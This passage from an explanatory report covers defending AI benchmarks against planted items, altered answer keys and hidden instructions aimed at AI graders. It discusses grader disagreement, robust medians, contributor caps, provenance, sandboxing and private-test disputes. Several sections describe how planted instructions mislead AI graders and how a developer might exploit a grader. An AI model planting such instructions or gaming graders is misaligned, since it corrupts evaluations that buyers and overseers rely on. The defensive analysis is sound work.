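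A second check can shorten the list if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, it would reduce the 517 items to about 41, 16 of them planted. Two statistics calculated from the same systems' results are unlikely to be that independent. A detector can also be systematically wrong, like the two filters that rated BenchDoor's poisoned items as less suspicious than clean ones.

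### Which items to audit first

A curator who has no suspicions can check a random sample. If 20 of 10,000 items are planted, an audit of 500 misses any particular one with probability 0.95, and finds at least one with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one planted item, a reviewer would need to check about 1,390 items. This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises a planted item on sight. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the 64% chance falls to about 40%.

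On average, the 500 items include only one of the 20 planted items, so the audit is useful mainly as a warning. A curator who finds one then has to check the same contributor's other work. In Pan's account, an intern's routine audit exposed the lenient annotator who had graded 11% of a company's test.

If the attacker wanted to change a ranking, auditing the items that decide the result is far more efficient than auditing a random sample. The buyer's 500-item test has 40 items that only A gets right and 30 that only B gets right. The attacker puts B ahead by changing six keys from A's correct answer to B's wrong one. B now scores on 36 items where A doesn't, including all six with false keys. Checking those 36 finds all six, while a random sample of 36 would contain fewer than one on average. This method also catches the key that favoured Q, which item-response analysis missed.

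On a pairwise leaderboard, curators can likewise start with the votes that have the highest influence scores. In either case, they need to know which comparison matters. With dozens of systems, it makes sense to begin with close contests for the top places and with systems just above a pass mark.

Curators need to search differently for attacks that don't change a ranking. For example, if someone has reworded a test's five questions about dangerous medical advice to hide a model's defect, a curator would find them only by reading the safety questions. A random audit is still worthwhile because it gives every item some chance of being inspected.

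### Disagreement between independent graders

Written responses may have no answer key to check, but a curator can send each response to two AI graders from different developers and look for large differences between the scores. Planted instructions often affect one grader much more than another. In the student-answer experiment, hand-written commands worked far better on Llama-3.1-8B than on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so comparing their scores would have exposed most of the attacks.

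The amount of disagreement that triggers a second look should depend on how much the graders normally differ. If this threshold is too high, an attack can stay below it, as in the Estonian essay example. An attack that works on both graders, such as a set of fabricated grading examples, may cause no disagreement.

A curator who has only one grader can compare its results across versions of the same submission. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose making several slightly altered copies of a submission, for example by paraphrasing it, and grading each one. An honest submission should get similar results, but one with a planted instruction may not, because the instruction may stop working when its wording changes. The test would miss an instruction that still works after paraphrasing.

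### Evidence of intent

None of these methods can show why an item is wrong. Finding the cause usually requires provenance records. Land and Bikel traced many of the false keys they examined to mechanical labelling rules and errors copied from older datasets. In the Thai exam that Truong and colleagues reviewed, software had apparently misread a seven as a three in one of the answer options, leaving the question with no correct answer. A saboteur could have made the same change. Pan lists three ways a company's test labels can become corrupted, only one of which involves malice.

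Hidden text is more suspicious because people rarely write white text on a white page by accident, but its purpose varies. Most of the CVs that Murray found contained a request for a favourable recommendation. One preprint instead contained an instruction to include a particular phrase in the review, so that its authors could detect AI reviewers. Conference organisers have also hidden similar text in papers, so a curator should read the instruction and find out who added it before accusing the author.

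A pattern across several items is better evidence than any single item. If six false keys were honest errors, each equally likely to help system A or system B, the probability that all six would favour B is 1 in 64. Finding such a pattern is a good reason to investigate if the curator already suspected B's developer, but it is much weaker evidence if the curator found it by comparing every pair among ten systems. There are 90 ways for one of the ten to be favoured over another, and some will look suspicious by chance.

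The developers of a system that clearly benefits from false keys may not have planted them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that the model saw the benchmark's data in training or that its developers tuned it too closely to the test, but the results can't show which.

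## How curators can limit the damage

Some planted items will get past every check, so curators also need ways to limit how much harm those items can do.

### Caps on contributors

The simplest limit is a cap on the share of a test that any one person may supply. Under a 1% cap, each contributor to the buyer's 500-item test could write at most five items. If all five were dishonest, they could move the gap between the systems by at most 2 percentage points. A leads by 2 points, so one contributor could create a tie but could not put B ahead.

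The cap has to limit each contributor's share of the score as well as their share of the items. If the buyer gave the three parts of the test equal weight, a contributor who wrote five programming tasks could exceed the 2-point limit. Capping each contributor at 1% of each part (three multiple-choice questions, one programming task and one written explanation) keeps them within that limit.

Curators also need to cap the share of a test that any one annotator grades. The lenient annotator in Pan's account had graded 11% of a company's test, enough to move a score gap by up to 22 points. But a 1% cap requires at least 100 annotators, and a small company or a narrow subject may not have that many.

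Twenty accounts under one person's control could supply a fifth of the test and move the gap by up to 40 points while each stayed within the cap, so curators have to check identities. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* requires each participant to give a name, an affiliation and details of two online accounts. The organisers approve every registration, and each person may join only one team. Curators could adapt these rules for competitors to cover people who write test items. This would make it harder for one person to run twenty accounts, but would not stop twenty colleagues from working together. Capping each employer's contributions would help with that, but might turn away honest specialists from a large university.

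Huang and colleagues mention authentication, rate limits and detection of malicious votes among the defences that other researchers have proposed for voting sites. The attacker that Oyarhoseini and colleagues simulated needed about 74 votes on average to move a model past a close rival. With a limit of ten votes per account, that attacker would need eight accounts.

### Medians and trimmed averages

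Curators can also limit the effect of extreme scores by combining scores with the median, the middle score, instead of the mean. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) describes a system in which five AI graders rate the harmfulness of a medical answer and software takes the median. If four graders give 0.1 and one gives 0.6, the mean is 0.2 but the median is still 0.1.

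When two of five graders are unreliable, the median of all five scores still falls within the range of the three reliable ones. The paper slightly overstates this by claiming that the result equals the median of those three. If the reliable graders give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two corrupted graders give 1.0, the median of all five is 0.4, while the median of the reliable scores is 0.2. Three bad graders can push the median anywhere, and having three is quite possible because graders often share weaknesses. In the student-answer experiment, fabricated examples raised the average mark from all five graders even with a warning in the prompt.

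Graders may also score several criteria at once, such as accuracy and clarity. *RoPoLL* (2026) compares three ways to combine such scores:

- The first takes the median of each criterion separately.
- A trimmed mean discards the graders farthest from the average and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the graders' scores.

If the reliable graders give about 2.5 out of 5 on each of two criteria and a corrupted grader is 2.5 points away on both, the straight-line distance between them is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. The corrupted grader therefore stands out more than it would on either criterion alone. *RoPoLL* uses the geometric median, partly because it doesn't require the curator to guess in advance how many graders are corrupt.

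Curators can apply the same idea to groups of items. Suppose the buyer divides the 500 items into five groups of 100. The table shows A's lead over B in each group, in percentage points, and three ways of combining those leads. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest leads.

| Situation | A's lead in each group | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted items | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
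| Six altered keys in one group | −9, 2, 2, 2, 1 | −0.4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Five altered keys spread over three groups | 3, 2, −2, −2, −1 | 0.0 | −1 | −0.3 |
| No planted items, but A is better only on the hard group | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The median and the trimmed mean both keep A ahead when the attacker puts all the altered keys in one group. But an attacker who knows the curator uses the median can spread the changes across groups and put B ahead with five altered keys, whereas the ordinary mean requires six.

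The last row shows how these methods can discard valid hard items. A really is better, but only on the hardest questions, and both methods treat that group as an outlier. Similarly, if only one of five graders notices that a medical answer recommends a dangerous dose, the median will not reflect the warning. It is therefore safer to keep the ordinary score and calculate the robust one as a check. When the two disagree, someone should read the items responsible.

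### Reversal counts

Beside each comparison, a curator could report the smallest number of changed items that would reverse it. For the buyer's test, the report might look like this:

| Conclusion | Marks | Altered answer keys needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A scores higher than B | 400 and 390 | 6 |
| A reaches the pass mark | 400, with 400 required | 1 |
| B misses the pass mark | 390, with 400 required | 10 |

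The count is most useful when compared with the contributor cap. One person with five items could make A fail but could not reverse either of the other conclusions. A buyer who sees the table knows to check the pass mark first, though a low count is not evidence of tampering.

Using published robustness methods to limit the damage from planted test items is new. Huang and colleagues encourage running their check, which uses influence scores, before publishing a ranking. They have calculated how many results they had to delete to change first place in several public datasets, including some that rank search systems and tennis players. On Search Arena, deleting 61 of 24,469 votes was enough. On the version of MT-Bench with an AI grader, it took 40 of 2,400.

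The method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also cause a reversal, so a curator should report a count of 61 as "61 or fewer". Oyarhoseini and colleagues stop searching after changing 5% of the votes, and finding no reversal by that point doesn't prove that none exists.

These researchers calculated the counts after the rankings had appeared. Apparently no major leaderboard routinely publishes such counts. Arena's rank spread instead shows uncertainty from ordinary variation in votes, and an attacker can make that uncertainty look smaller. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues added 25 well-chosen votes, their measure of a leaderboard's total uncertainty fell by roughly 1%, about ten times as much as when they deleted or reversed votes.

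### Provenance and frozen versions

Provenance records help a curator trace a planted item, and they also help the curator check for planted items before anyone finds one. The curator can recalculate the ranking with each contributor's items removed in turn, then look closely at any contributor whose removal changes the winner.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that curators should publish these records in a standard form, along with the items and each system's responses. Developers could then recognise test items and remove them from training data, which would also block some of the routes that BenchDoor uses.

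Official guidance covers part of this work. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide called AI 800-2, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The guide's practices are voluntary, and it is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including the United States and the European Union, built on the draft in its own guidance.

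The Network advises evaluators to give every version of a test a three-part number, such as v1.0.0. The first part changes when the design changes significantly, the second when someone adds or adjusts material, and the third when someone fixes a bug. Evaluators should also record the model version, the company that hosts it, all settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code. They should keep full logs of the tested system's responses and the AI grader's verdicts.

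This guidance is for evaluators who use existing tests, so it doesn't cover how a curator should recruit contributors or review their items. It recommends that evaluators inspect items by hand where possible and document each change to prompts or scoring, along with its effect on the results. A curator who tried ten grading templates and kept the one that favoured B would then have to record this or go against the guidance.

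A digital signature protects a frozen version better than a hash alone. The curator signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who takes over the hosting account could replace both the file and a hash stored beside it, but could not sign the altered file without the secret key. The curator should therefore keep that key outside the hosting account. Like a hash, a signature can't reveal items planted before the version was frozen.

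### Separating what should not mix

A downloaded benchmark may contain programs as well as questions, and a buyer who runs them is trusting strangers' code. The Network recommends running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that cannot affect the rest of the computer, and turning off internet access where the test doesn't need it.

For the buyer's programming tasks, one sandbox could run the system under test and pass only its finished function to a second sandbox, which holds the test program. Neither sandbox should contain passwords or be able to edit the stored scores of other tasks. The buyer can delete both after each task so that nothing carries over to the next. These steps limit the damage a malicious test program can do, but they don't correct a biased one.

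AI graders need a similar separation between the evaluator's instructions and the work they grade. Markers and warnings in the prompt gave only partial protection in tests, so it also makes sense to limit what a misled grader can do. A grader that receives one response at a time, has no tools and can return only a whole number from 1 to 10 can give that response the wrong score but cannot directly lower the score of any other.

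Curators can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the AI grader less to decide. The Network advises evaluators to weigh AI graders against scoring by fixed rules. If a question asks for a journey time, ordinary software can compare the number with the answer key, and no instruction in the response can make it accept 95 instead of 85.

### Human review

The Network treats a comparison between automated scores and human judgements, on a representative sample, as one of the most important steps in automated grading. It also mentions a statistical method, prediction-powered inference, that uses such a sample to correct the automated score:

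corrected score = average AI mark on all responses + average (human mark − AI mark) on the sample.

Suppose an AI grader accepts 82% of a system's 1,000 responses. People mark a random 100 of the 1,000 and find nine that the grader wrongly accepted and two that it wrongly rejected. The grader's score on this sample is 7 points too high, so the corrected score for the system is 75%. With a sample of 100, the correction has a standard error of about 3 points.

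The buyer should correct the scores for A and B separately. If B's developer has learned to exploit the grader, a correction averaged over both systems would lower B's score too little and A's too much. A random sample can also miss an attack that affects only a few responses.

A person should review the responses behind any decision with serious consequences, such as failing a student, making a large purchase or releasing a possibly dangerous system. The reviewer should mark them before seeing the AI's score.

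### Corrections and new scores

Epoch AI's handling of FrontierMath is a good example of how to correct a test in public. The organisation puts dates in the names of its problem sets, numbers each version and keeps a public list of changes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026 to the hardest group of problems, each using a different remedy.

In one case the scoring software was at fault. Epoch AI had kept the models' earlier solutions, so it could rescore them, and five model configurations received credit. In the other case the problem itself was wrong, so the old solutions couldn't be reused. Epoch AI ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10% on this group of problems, and two configurations solved it.

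The 10% threshold saved money but gave weaker models no chance to earn the mark. Each of the 48 private problems was worth about 2 percentage points, which could matter in a close comparison between two of those models.

Later that year, Epoch AI also warned users about the much larger revision a month before the corrected version was ready. The old version is still available for comparison. According to Backlist, Epoch AI first published new scores for a selection of notable models and planned to add others. A buyer shouldn't compare one model's score on the old version with another's on the new one.

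A curator can make it harder for a dishonest repairer to favour one system by having reviewers decide on each correction before they see which system it helps. The curator should then publish the old and new answers, the reason for the change, who approved it and how it affected each system's score. If the test is secret, the curator may have to show the answers to an outside auditor instead.

Ganhotra would require an audit trail for every leaderboard, covering the results of manual review, hidden requirements in the tests and checks for leakage. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the curator should also publish a score for that part.

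### The dispute over private tests

Many curators keep their items secret or replace them regularly, mainly to prevent leakage. Secrecy also makes planted items less effective, because an attacker who can't see how the systems answered can't tell which answer keys to alter. It won't stop an insider who has access to the responses.

Government testing is one of the stronger cases for secrecy. In October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with NIST's AI testing centre. It measures how models handle requests that could serve useful or harmful purposes. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale argues that governments need their own tests because models become too closely fitted to widely distributed ones.

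*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that regularly replacing the questions makes it hard to track progress over time, and that new questions soon end up in training data once they are public. Keeping the test private also has limits. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of leakage and finds that a private test set addresses only one.

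Critics of private tests object that outsiders can't check them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that score changes are harder to interpret when nobody can see the questions, and that developers can still test many versions privately and publish only the best result. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes a conflict of interest at companies that supply training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models on private leaderboards. Some developers even advertise scores on their own internal tests. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark. OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks.

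#### FrontierMath's funding

Some of the best evidence for both sides comes from FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but a reserved set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

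The public learned of the funding only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. The first announcement also left out the details of ownership and access. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them an AI company was paying. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

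Defenders of private tests can argue that the arrangement produced something valuable. Research-level problems are expensive to write, OpenAI paid for them, and secrecy kept them out of most companies' training data. Epoch AI remained free to publish unfavourable results. Epoch AI told critics in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and had supported the reserved set.

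Critics can answer that the agreement was only verbal and that outsiders could not verify it. OpenAI had the solutions to most of a test on which it competed with other companies. Secrecy also kept outside mathematicians from finding the benchmark's many errors. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or altered any of them, but a buyer had to trust that it had not.

The reserved set helps, but with only 50 problems it may be too small to reveal a modest advantage from seeing the solutions. If a model solves a quarter of the problems and the two sets are equally hard, its score on the reserved set would have to be about 13 percentage points lower than its score on the other 250 problems for the difference to be statistically significant.

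#### Compromises

Some curators keep only part of the material secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps its scored items private but publishes its method, its results and 10 to 20 unused grammar items per language. Readers can judge the style and difficulty of the questions from these examples, although a dishonest curator could choose examples that are better than the real items. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) includes a category for tests that publish their questions but not the answers. Outsiders can check these tests for ambiguous questions, but they can't check the answer key for false answers.

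A trusted organisation could also run the test. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme from July 2026 in which data providers submit questions, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models without letting anyone train on the questions. The organisation running the test could also audit the answer keys. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* describes an earlier proposal, TRUCE, that includes such audits, but warns that such private testing creates bottlenecks.

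Encryption can reduce the trust required. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* a test of one of Google's Gemini models in which neither side saw the other's material. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the evaluator first writes the prompts and code using a mock version of the system. The model's parameters and the prompts then travel over encrypted connections to an enclave, a part of a computer whose contents the hardware keeps encrypted. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

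Running the evaluation in an enclave protects the questions from the developer more reliably than a promise not to store them, but it makes a planted item even harder to notice. A developer whose model lost marks to a false answer key could not see the question or the model's answer. An independent auditor would therefore have to check the items before they went into the enclave.

Releasing a test's answers after a delay still lets everyone check the test eventually. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten research questions under the name First Proof. They posted the answers in encrypted form on 6 February and planned to reveal them a week later, according to the Greek newspaper report *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, 2026). Because the encrypted answers were already public, the mathematicians could not quietly change one after seeing how AI systems had responded.

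A curator who wants to keep a test secret while it is in use can publish a hash of each item and its answer on the first day, then release the items when the test retires. Anyone can then confirm that the released items match the hashes. The curator should add a long random string to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who knew a multiple-choice question could hash it with each of the four options and see which one matched. The release would come too late for a buyer who had already chosen the wrong system because of a false answer key, but contributors would know that outsiders will eventually read what they wrote.
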